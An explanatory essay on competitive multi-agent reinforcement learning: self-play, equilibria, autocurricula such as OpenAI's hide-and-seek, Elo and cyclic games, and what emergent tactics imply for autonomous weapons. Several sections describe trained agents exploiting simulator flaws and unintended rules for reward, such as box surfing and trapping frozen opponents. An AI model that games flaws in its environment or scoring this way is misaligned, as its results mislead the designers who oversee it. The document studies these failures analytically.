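# Emergent strategies and exploits in competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what they imply for opposing autonomous weapons

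## What do self-play, best response and exploit mean?

In competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more programs learn by playing against each other. Nobody tells them how to play, and they improve by trial and error over a very large number of games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits this way of training with strategies that surpass human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Some of the strategies surprise the programs' developers. A surprising strategy may be a sound idea that nobody had thought of, but it may also depend on a bug in the game or a bad habit of one particular opponent. It is important to tell these apart if the game is a simulated battle and the program might later steer a weapon.

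### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning a program that acts, inside an environment, meaning everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, say, or the position of the pieces on a board) and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Training runs this loop over and over and adjusts the policy so that the rewards go up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, writes the goal as a single quantity to maximise:

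V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a when the world is in state s, and E is an average over everything random in the environment and the policy. R is the only part of the formula that reflects what the designers want. The average is taken over the environment in which the agent trains, which may differ from the one the designers had in mind. If a difference between the two makes extra reward available, a policy that uses it to get that reward scores higher.

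Now suppose the environment contains a second learner. From the first agent's side the other one is simply part of the environment, because what happens after an action depends partly on what the other does. For two agents i and j, the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when agent i takes action aᵢ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) · πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

where the sum runs over the actions aⱼ open to the other agent. T stands for the rules or the physics, and it stays fixed. But πⱼ is the other agent's policy, and that changes as agent j learns. So Tᵢ changes too, although nobody has touched the rules, and an action that paid off early in training can lose later on. The technical name for this is non-stationarity. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook treatment, call it a central problem of the field. A lone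 learner already faces a mild form of it, since the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, and its own policy keeps changing. With several learners the trouble is worse. The known proofs that learning will settle down cover only restricted settings, in some cases games with just two agents and two actions each.

"The best policy" has a clear meaning for an agent alone in a fixed environment, but when another learner is present, which policy is best depends on how that learner behaves.

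### Best response and equilibrium

Game theory has more than one answer, and rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to illustrate the ones relevant here. Both players choose simultaneously. The table shows the reward for the player who picks the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player's reward is the same number with the sign flipped, so the two rewards add up to zero in every cell. A game like this, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, is zero-sum. Chess and Go are also zero-sum. Whether a game is zero-sum depends on how it is scored, so a simulated battle scored +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser is zero-sum, even if both sides would lose a great deal in a real one.

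A best response is the policy that scores highest against a particular fixed opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Mixing the three moves can't average more than paper alone, so the best response is to play paper every time. A best response to one opponent can do badly against another. Here, an opponent who noticed the pattern and switched to scissors would win every round.

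Finding a best response is conceptually simple, even in a big game. Freezing the opponent's policy, πⱼ, makes the environment stationary again, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning applies. But the opponent, or a copy of it, must be available for as many practice games as the training needs.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. Against a player who mixes evenly, rock, paper and scissors each win, lose and draw a third of the time, so every policy averages zero and is a best response. But a best response to even mixing does not always form an equilibrium with it. If one player always plays rock and the other mixes evenly, the even mixer would gain by switching to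 paper.

The zero in this example is the value of the game, the average result that each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite table like the one above has a solution of this kind. A game may have several solutions, but they all give the same value.

An equilibrium policy is therefore safe, but it doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against the player who favours rock, the even mixer averages 0, while the specialist averages +0.25 but becomes beatable. A player at equilibrium can also announce the odds of each throw, though not the next throw itself, without losing anything by it, as Albrecht and colleagues point out for two-player zero-sum games generally. A player with a bad habit benefits from keeping it secret, because an opponent who learns of it can train against it.

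The guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. Murphy uses the same payoffs as Albrecht and colleagues: 7 for a driver who stays while the other swerves, 2 for the one who swerves, 6 each if both swerve, and 0 each if both stay. "I stay, you swerve" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "you stay, I swerve". If each driver plays his part of the equilibrium that favours him, both stay and they crash, because their policies come from different equilibria and do not form one together.

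### Self-play

One can solve rock-paper-scissors by hand, but nobody can solve Go or an air battle this way, because each row of the table would have to be a complete plan for every situation that might arise. The usual substitute is self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. The agent starts with a more or less random policy and plays against a copy. The training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever won, a copy of the improved agent becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats.

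In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the games are neither hopeless nor trivial. The method needs no human players or records of human games. It can also be fast, since a single policy learns from the experience of both sides. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached champion level at backgammon this way in the early 1990s. Each copy must be able to play either side, which is straightforward when both sides have the same pieces and the same aim. In a game with unequal roles, such as a chase, one network can still play both if its observation includes its role.

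Some researchers use "self-play" more loosely. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish "policy self-play", where a policy trains directly against itself, from "algorithm self-play", where all the agents use the same learning algorithm but may learn quite different policies. Policy self-play is the sense that matters here. They contrast self-play with "mixed-play", in which the agents use different learning algorithms, as when programs from different firms trade in the same market.

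Self-play trains a policy to beat recent copies of itself, which does not imply that it gets better against unfamiliar opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response against its latest copy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Trainers typically use several versions of the policy as opponents, which Murphy describes as a way to avoid overfitting, that is, fitting the policy too closely to one opponent. But even a large set of old copies contains only the habits that this training run happened to produce.

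### Three things called exploits

In game theory, exploiting an opponent means profiting from the opponent's mistakes, while in computer security an exploit is a way of using a flaw in software. People who work on learning agents use the word in both senses, and sometimes also for a strategy that is merely clever and unexpected.

In an invented game, a pursuer drone has two minutes to come within three metres of an evader drone among some buildings. If it succeeds, the pursuer scores +1 and the evader −1; if it fails, the scores are reversed. Both drones learn in a simulator by self-play. The designers then freeze the pursuer and keep training the evader alone until it escapes nearly every time. At least three different things might have happened.

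The first possibility is a simulator exploit, a strategy that works only because the simulation differs from what it is meant to represent. Suppose the simulator checks for collisions twenty times a second. An evading drone diving at thirty metres a second covers a metre and a half between checks, which is more than the thickness of a wall, so it often passes through and learns to dive at walls. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar exploit in a hide-and-seek game, where agents rode on top of boxes because the simulation let them push themselves along while off the ground.

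Or the evader may have found an opponent exploit, a strategy that works because one particular policy has a weakness. For example, the evader flies into the open, stops and hovers. The pursuer steers toward where it predicts its target will be a moment later, and it trained only against evaders that kept moving. It overshoots the stationary target, turns, overshoots again and runs out of time. The simulated physics may be accurate, but a different pursuer, even a crude one that flies straight at its target, would catch the hovering drone within seconds.

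In the remaining case, the evader climbs hard at the start, while the pursuer is still searching for it, and then trades height for speed whenever the pursuer gets close. The designers had expected it to dodge around buildings. This is an unanticipated strategy, meaning one that the designers did not foresee and that works without a simulator flaw or a weak opponent. Such a strategy may already be familiar to other people. Fighter pilots, for example, have known the value of height since the First World War. A capable pursuer may well find a way to beat the evader's strategy.

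The learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between these three evaders during training. An evader's average score depends on its own policy, the simulator's rules and the pursuer's policy, but the algorithm receives only the score. An escape earns +1 whether the evader dives at walls, which relies on an error in the rules, or hovers, which relies on a quirk of the pursuer.

We can tell them apart by changing one ingredient at a time. The dive stops working in a simulator with finer collision checks, and the hovering stops working against pursuers that somebody else trained. The climb should keep working after both changes. In practice the sorting will be messier. The hovering trick might depend on how the simulated camera draws a motionless object, in which case it relies on both the opponent and the simulator. A second simulator may also share the faults of the first. The label "unanticipated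 strategy" is therefore always somewhat provisional, because it means only that the strategy has kept working under the changes anyone has tried.

The difference determines how useful a discovery is outside the game. The dive would crash a real drone into the first wall it met, so that finding is useful only for repairing the simulator. The hovering trick could be very useful to someone about to face that particular pursuer, or to the pursuer's owner as a bug report, but almost useless to anyone else. Finding it took a frozen copy of the pursuer to practise on, and it could stop working if the owner retrains the pursuer. The climb should work in most chases between similar drones, to the extent that the simulator correctly models the energy needed to climb. But the other side can discover it too, with its own simulator and without any spying, so the advantage may not last.

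Armed forces want such discoveries. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study commissioned by the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives as one goal using AI to discover tactics that would get better results from existing military equipment. Suppose two states each train a weapon's policy in secret, in their own simulators and against their own copies. The two policies' first meeting would be mixed-play, a setting for which Albrecht and colleagues knew of no benchmark of deep-learning methods in 2024. The meeting might happen during a crisis and at machine speed, leaving little time to work out why a tactic had suddenly succeeded or failed. Neither side could have properly established beforehand which of its tactics would work against the other, because the most informative test is a run against the other side's actual system, and neither has a copy of that system.

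## How does competition lead agents to strategies nobody programmed?

An evader drone has no reason to use time and energy climbing until it faces a pursuer that can catch it in level flight. Once the evader climbs, the pursuer has a new problem to solve. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) called this kind of exchange an autocurriculum, in which competing agents keep creating new tasks for each other as they adapt. A researcher normally arranges the tasks in a machine learning curriculum, often from easy to hard, but in an autocurriculum they arise without anyone arranging them.

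Their example is a solitaire game on a Go board, in which a single player places black stones and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the game into Go, which people have studied for millennia. The board is the same and the rules are hardly longer, so nearly all the difficulty comes from the opponent.

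### How one strategy creates the next task

In this example, a hider and a seeker compete in an arena with movable boxes and a ramp. The figures below are invented and give the seeker's chance of winning.

| | Seeker only chases | Seeker also uses the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| **Hider runs** | 50% | 50% |
| **Hider builds a fort** | 10% | 60% |

While the hider only runs, a seeker that pushes the ramp about by chance wins no more often than before, so training does not reinforce the habit. Then the hider discovers that it can wall itself in with boxes. A seeker that uses the ramp to get over the wall now wins six times as often as one that only chases, so training starts to reinforce the actions that got it over. Once the seeker is good with the ramp, the fort alone leaves the hider worse off than running did. The hider now benefits from stopping the seeker from using the ramp, which would not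 have helped it at any earlier point.

In the notation of the previous section, πⱼ has changed, which changes Tᵢ and therefore the best response. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". The agent tries new things without setting out to explore, because the reward for its old behaviour has dropped. They also separate the choice of a strategy from the skill of carrying it out. A seeker must be able to steer a ramp before it can use one to beat a fort, so each change of strategy on one side also gives the other side a new problem of movement and timing.

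The sequence may not continue. The agents may exhaust the game's useful strategies or cycle through the same few forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. One side may also get so far ahead that the other has no wins to learn from.

### Evolved creatures and simulated wrestlers

The idea of getting complexity out of competition is older than deep learning. Karl Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, presents simulated animals from 1994, some of which he had evolved to fight over a cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of it, and after eight seconds of simulated time the program measured their distances from it, d₁ and d₂. The first creature's score was

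f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second's was the same with the distances swapped. A creature could therefore do well by reaching the cube or by keeping its rival away from it. The better scorers had offspring, with random changes to both their bodies and the circuits that moved them. No creature learned anything during its life, but the population faced a moving target all the same, because each score depended on who else was in it. A variety of strategies and counter-strategies evolved.

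Some creatures grew very tall and won by toppling onto the cube. Sims did not want this, so he changed the rules of the contest to start taller bodies farther back. Toppling was a legitimate, if inelegant, strategy because gravity works the same way outside the simulator. In related experiments, a fault in the simulated physics let some creatures move by hitting themselves with their own paddles. This was a simulator exploit, which is fixed by repairing the physics. Sims also shows a reel of outtakes containing what he calls "unexpected methods of cheating".

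Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They put two simulated bodies, either humanoids or four-legged "ants", into one of four contests: a race to opposite goals, a race past a blocker, sumo wrestling, and a penalty kick. Winning earned 1,000 points, and losing usually cost 1,000. A humanoid that can't stand up will practically never win by luck, so the agents also received small rewards at every step for things like standing and moving forward. These rewards faded to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

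The agents learned much that they were not directly rewarded for. The blocker raised its arm, and the runner learned to duck under it. One wrestler charged, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents with the early rewards left on throughout. These wrestlers just stood up and moved to the middle of the ring, the kickers carried the ball instead of kicking it, and the agents trained mainly on winning clearly beat them. So competition, rather than the early rewards, seems to have produced the interesting behaviour. The designers did, however, give the goalkeeper extra points for touching the ball and staying on its feet, because this made its defending look more realistic.

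Some of the skill carried over to a task without an opponent. The team put a sumo wrestler in a simulated wind, which had been absent from its training, and compared it with an agent trained only to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179. In the strongest wind, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

When agents always trained against the newest version of their opponent, one side tended to get ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked better. Among humanoid wrestlers, the agent that practised against versions from the more recent half of training won 63% of its bouts against agents trained in other ways, while the one that practised against only the newest version won 25%. Very long training against one opponent also produced policies that did well against that opponent but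 poorly against others. Training three policies in a pool reduced this problem for the humanoids but made little difference to the ants. League training, covered in a later section, develops the same remedy on a much larger scale.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum is the hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues ran at OpenAI. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. A game lasts 240 time steps, and for the first 96 the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider gets +1 at each step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Any agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points.

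An agent can move, grab a nearby object, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents within a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view. No reward depends directly on boxes or ramps, so handling them helps an agent only if it changes who can see whom.

The agents went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase, and the hiders learned to run away.
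2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to move boxes together or against walls and lock them, making a fort.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort and jump in.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders learned to spend part of the preparation time dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to "surf". They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort.
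6. The hiders learned to lock every box before building. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this at 458 million games.

Seekers took a long time to learn surfing because, at that stage, individual box or ramp movements gained them nothing until they completed the whole sequence. The hiders' defence of locking all the boxes only partly worked. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked every box, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. Larger teams divided the work, and two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, while three locked 36% more.

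Box surfing was possible because of how the designers had programmed movement. When an agent chooses to move, the simulator applies a force directly to its body, whether or not it is touching the floor. This shortcut is harmless when the agent is on the floor, since a real robot could get the same force by pushing against the floor with its wheels or legs. But an agent can also stand on a box and grab it, which ties the two together, so the force that moves the agent moves the box too. A person standing on a real crate can't propel it across a room by holding on and straining forwards, because there is nothing outside the crate to push against. Learning algorithms had exploited much the same error about 25 years earlier, in Sims's self-paddling creatures.

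Besides box surfing, Baker and colleagues report hiders that fled the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents that exploited small inaccuracies in the physics engine. The 10-point penalty discourages running away. In a simpler arena with one fixed room, the designers also penalised agents for taking objects outside. Such penalties discourage a behaviour without changing the simulator. The designers added no penalty for box surfing, and in the published runs the hiders found a way to counter it. The team listed building environments without such unwanted behaviour as a problem for future research.

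### Which stages were exploits?

Nobody programmed any of the six stages, but the first four did not surprise the team, according to Quanta Magazine. A person given the same objects might also build forts, use ramps and take ramps away, and none of these strategies depends on a flaw in the physics. The lock is an artificial rule, but it works as the designers intended, and a real bolt could do the same job. These four stages are therefore learned strategies that the designers more or less expected, rather than simulator exploits.

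The team had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge. Surfing surprised them, and OpenAI's post on the experiment listed it among strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". As noted earlier, surfing also exploited the simulator, and it should stop working if the simulator applied the force only to agents touching the floor. Press accounts presented it as inventive tool use, and in a sense it was, since the seekers combined a ramp and a box in a way no one had shown them.

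Surf defence is harder to classify. Locking a box does not depend on the flaw, but locking all of them is worth the time only because seekers can surf. In a corrected simulator, the same hiders would waste much of their preparation on a threat that was gone. The seekers' exploit had shaped the hiders' policy, even though the hiders did not use the flaw themselves. Someone who inspected only the hiders would see cautious, sensible-looking behaviour and might never suspect that it resulted from a physics error.

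A better example of an unanticipated strategy comes from a variant of the game in which Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around the middle of a walled arena. Whenever either of the two seekers collected a pellet, the seekers gained 3 points and the three hiders lost 3. The designers hoped that the hiders would build one big fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third waited at a distance and then quickly brought a box. The team found this "completely surprising."

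The variant already had a small penalty for hiders that went near the walls after the preparation phase. When the designers removed it, the trap appeared in half the training time, and one hider stayed inside with the trapped seekers. When they applied the penalty during preparation as well, training took twice as long, but the hiders still built the trap. They stayed near the middle and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers away. None of this requires an error in the physics, but it does depend on a rule the designers had not thought through, which allows frozen players to be pushed around. One could argue that this makes it a loophole and not a strategy, because if the frozen seekers are meant to stand for opponents who have not arrived yet, pushing them is a simulator exploit. The classification depends on what the game is supposed to represent, which is unclear for a food-guarding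 game with invented rules.

### What the progression depended on

Not every run reached all six stages. With the standard settings, which used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play for each policy update, agents in the team's test of scale took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence (somewhat more than the 110 million games that the stage-by-stage counts add up to). Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of games needed. Baker and colleagues write that runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged, but OpenAI's post says only that they did not reach ramp defence in the number of games allotted, so they might have reached it eventually.

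Training also relied on information that the agents did not have when playing. The algorithm trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate future reward, and in the standard set-up this network receives information about the whole arena, including whatever is hidden from the agent. When this second network was limited to the agent's own view, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same amount of computing.

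Varied arenas also led to more stages of strategy. With random walls and rooms, all six stages appeared even when each team had a single member and every game had seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, varied teams reached four stages, and single agents reached only two, in which hiders ran away and in some cases carried boxes as shields. This is a little surprising, because a more varied arena is in principle harder to master. Variety probably helps because some games happen to make the next strategy easy to discover by chance. A hider that starts next to a box and a half-closed room has little left to do to build a fort. Roboticists also vary their simulators, but they do it to get policies that work on physical machines, which a later section covers.

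It is therefore hard to infer much from a training run that produces no unexpected strategies. A smaller batch or a plainer arena can prevent four of the six stages from appearing, so the run may have been too small or too uniform to produce any surprises. After roughly 110 million games, the team believed it had seen the last stage, but two more followed.

### How general were the learned skills?

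Baker and colleagues devised five tests with the same kinds of objects to find out what the agents had learned besides hide-and-seek. They gave the hide-and-seek agents some further training on each test, then compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously trained with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the exploring agents and the agents trained from scratch on three tests: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall on each side. On the fifth test, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as the agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer, even though they had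 already built shelters in millions of games.

Progress through the six stages did not help much either. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning. But agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest on the two building tests. The team suspected that the skills were too closely tied to particular situations in the game for the agents to reuse them in further training. Learning to build forts in the game is therefore not evidence of a general ability to build.

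### Language models and programs since 2025

More recent work applies the same principle to large language models, which start with a lot of general knowledge. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker, and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, with its current side given in its instructions, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The goal was to see whether competition would improve reasoning in general, rather than to master the games.

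Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, raised its average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5% after 400 training steps. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised its average to 39.7%. These gains are much larger than those from hide-and-seek, but they were smaller for models that had already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained on reasoning tasks went from 60.4% to 61.8%. Perhaps the games partly brought out abilities the base models had picked up from text, in which case competition created less new ability than the largest gain suggests.

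Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with practice against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model that practised against Gemini raised its win rate from zero to 62.5%, which they take as a sign that it had learned to exploit Gemini. The self-play model kept winning about half its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign that self-play kept the opponent matched to the model's skill. The win rates alone can't establish either conclusion, because a model that was simply getting better would also win more often against Gemini, and a model that had stopped improving would also win half its games against its recent self. Scores on the reasoning tests are stronger evidence, since they levelled off with the fixed opponent and kept rising with self-play.

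In some games one side has an advantage, such as moving first, so self-play can give a model credit for a win that came from that advantage. The team corrected for this by subtracting the average result for each side in each game. Without the correction, the models almost stopped writing out their reasoning, and the test scores fell from 44% to 40%.

In other studies, the language model writes the players instead of playing. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the 1984 programming game Core War, in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. Because the warriors' code sits in this memory, where any of them can write, a warrior can sabotage its rivals, copy itself, or rewrite its own instructions. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and modified the warriors, and a search procedure kept the best of each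 behavioural type. As with Sims's creatures, the improvement came from selection, since the language model itself learned nothing.

The team first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. This suggests that most of them exploited the particular opponent they were evolved to fight. The team then ran the contest in rounds, evolving a new warrior in each round to do well against earlier winners, up to ten of them in the longest version. Over 96 such runs, the warriors got better and better against human-written warriors they had never faced, and one of the best beat or tied about 85% of them. Evolving against ten earlier winners instead of one also cut the number of rock-paper-scissors loops among the warriors by 77%.

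Kumar and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that warriors from separate runs became more alike in how they fared against the human-written opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. This lends some support to the earlier suggestion that rivals could discover each other's tactics independently. However, the tendency was weak and visible only when the team pooled many runs. All the runs also used the same language model, simulator and search procedure, whereas two rival states would probably share none of these.

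## Why can self-play go round in circles?

Researchers usually judge progress in self-play by whether the newest version of an agent beats the previous one. The rock-paper-scissors learner described earlier passes this test forever without getting better. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because no move is better than the others overall. In most games, some policies are clearly stronger than others, so a learner may improve for a long time before it starts going round in circles.

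### Four agents and one rating

Suppose a game has only four possible policies, A, B, C and D. Each figure is the chance that the row's policy beats the column's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| **B** | 30% | – | 70% | 90% |
| **C** | 70% | 30% | – | 90% |
| **D** | 10% | 10% | 10% | – |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so these three are non-transitive. D is simply weak.

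Training starts from D, and each new version is a best response to the one before it. A, B and C do equally well against D, so suppose the learner becomes A. The best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. After four updates the learner has beaten its predecessor four times, once with a 90% win rate and three times with 70%, but only the first update made it stronger overall. Someone who looked only at those win rates would think it was still improving.

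Rating the agents doesn't reveal the problem either. The most common rating system is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that it is still in wide use, including for ranking language models. Each player i has a single rating rᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Elo ratings go up after a win and down after a loss, and they settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If all four agents play each other equally often, A, B and C have identical records and get the same rating, so Elo predicts 50% for every game among them and doesn't help in choosing between them. D ends up about 382 points lower, which correctly predicts that it loses 90% of its games.

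None of the three policies is safe alone, but a player is safe if they pick A, B or C with equal probability before each game. An opponent who always uses A wins 50% against A, 70% against B and 30% against C, which averages 50%. Opponents who always use B or C also average 50%, and one who always uses D wins only 10%. No policy in the table does better than 50% against this mixture, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium policy. The guarantee covers only these four policies, and a fifth could still beat A, B and C.

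### Splitting a table into two parts

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed how to separate the part of a results table that a rating can capture from the part that it can't. They first convert each probability pᵢⱼ into log-odds:

Lᵢⱼ = ln( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) )

An even chance becomes 0, 70% becomes +0.85, 30% becomes −0.85, and 90% becomes +2.20. Every entry can then be written as a sum:

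Lᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ, where rᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of agents, and rᵢ is agent i's average log-odds against everyone in the table, counting 0 against itself. The difference rᵢ − rⱼ is the transitive part, which depends only on how good each agent is on average. The remainder, cᵢⱼ, is the cyclic part. It adds up to zero along each row, so an agent that does better than its rating against some opponents must do worse than its rating against others. The same remainder comes from going round every possible trio:

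cᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ (Lᵢⱼ + Lⱼₖ + Lₖᵢ)

If the three log-odds in the bracket add up to zero for every trio, the cyclic part is zero and Elo ratings can reproduce the whole table. For A, B and C, each log-odds is about 0.85, and the three add up to about 2.54.

In the example, A, B and C each have a rating of 2.20 / 4 = 0.55, and D has −6.59 / 4 = −1.65. The difference between these ratings, 2.20, fully explains D's losses. The ratings predict 0 for games among the other three, so the ±0.85 in those games is all cyclic. The transitive and cyclic parts of the table are geometrically at right angles, so their squared sizes add up. By that measure, the table is 87% transitive and 13% cyclic. But once the learner stops playing D, the transitive part no longer distinguishes between its options, and the cyclic part determines every further update.

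Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extended the result from finite tables to all the policies a neural network could represent. They also explain why self-play works as well as it does, using two extremes, though few games are purely one or the other. In a purely transitive game, the policy that does best against one opponent does best against all of them, so beating the latest version means beating every earlier one too. The choice of opponent matters only because an agent learns little from one it almost always beats, a problem self-play avoids. In a purely cyclic game, every policy's results average out to zero across all opponents, so no policy is stronger overall than another.

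Cycles also occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues' 2018 paper includes one among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on a network for judging positions, a version that relied on a network for suggesting moves, and an older program called Zen. The judging version beat the suggesting version in 70% of games, the suggesting version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the judging version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extended rating, which adds two numbers per program to approximate the cyclic part, predicted the right favourite in all three, although a model with three numbers per program instead of one will nearly always fit better.

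### Ratings that depend on the company

When a table has a cyclic part, ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that at least two match schedules will then give the same players different final ratings. In the example without D, if A and C never meet, A settles 147 points above B, and B 147 above C. Elo then gives A an 84% chance of beating C, but A would actually win 30% of the time. If A and B never meet instead, B is rated highest and A lowest. Hamilton and colleagues also proved that any fixed schedule linking all the players has exactly one set of final ratings, so settled ratings are no evidence that the players form a ladder.

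Copies of an agent have a similar effect. Adding a second copy of B to the original table gives A another opponent that it usually beats and C another that it usually loses to. A now has the highest rating, and C drops below both A and B, although C still beats A 70% of the time. A self-play run saves many near-copies of the same policy, so this can easily happen by accident. To prevent it, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018 rating each agent by its results against the equilibrium mixture, a method they call Nash averaging. A, B and C would then tie, however many copies of B there were. Nash averaging is defined only for two-player zero-sum games, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general method that copies do not distort.

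Elo can misrank players even when there are no cycles. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is favoured against both opponents, but Elo ranks B first because B has more wins in total. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) analyses a family of such cases and shows that "transitive" in the formula above is stricter than the usual meaning, because it requires the log-odds to add up exactly as well as the absence of loops. A large cyclic part is therefore a reason to look for loops, but doesn't prove that there are any. Bertrand and colleagues propose a different split that ranks these three players correctly.

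### The spinning-top hypothesis

How much the cyclic part matters in practice depends on where the loops are. If they occur mainly among mediocre policies, a learner that gets past them can then improve steadily. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this is the case in the games people like to play. It pictures all the strategies in a game as a spinning top standing on its point, where height represents overall strength and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat one another in loops. The top is widest around the middle, because there are many different ways to be mediocre, and narrows towards both the strongest strategies and those that lose to nearly everything.

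Their reasoning is partly about why games become popular. They argue that people keep playing a game if practice helps them win, which requires a strong transitive part, and if the game allows a variety of styles, which produces loops. They expect style to matter less among experts.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle of the top can be enormously wide. Their proof uses numbered strategies, each of which begins the game by encoding its number in its moves. Both players then know which strategy they face, look up in a shared list which of the two should win, and play to produce that result. If each player can send n bits while either side can still win, there are about 2ⁿ such strategies, and the list can make them beat one another in any pattern, including a single loop through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 47 such strategies. In Go, each player can fill half of the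 board in an order that encodes about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft or Dota, each player can send at least 36,000 bits. In rock-paper-scissors, players can send no bits, because a single move decides the game.

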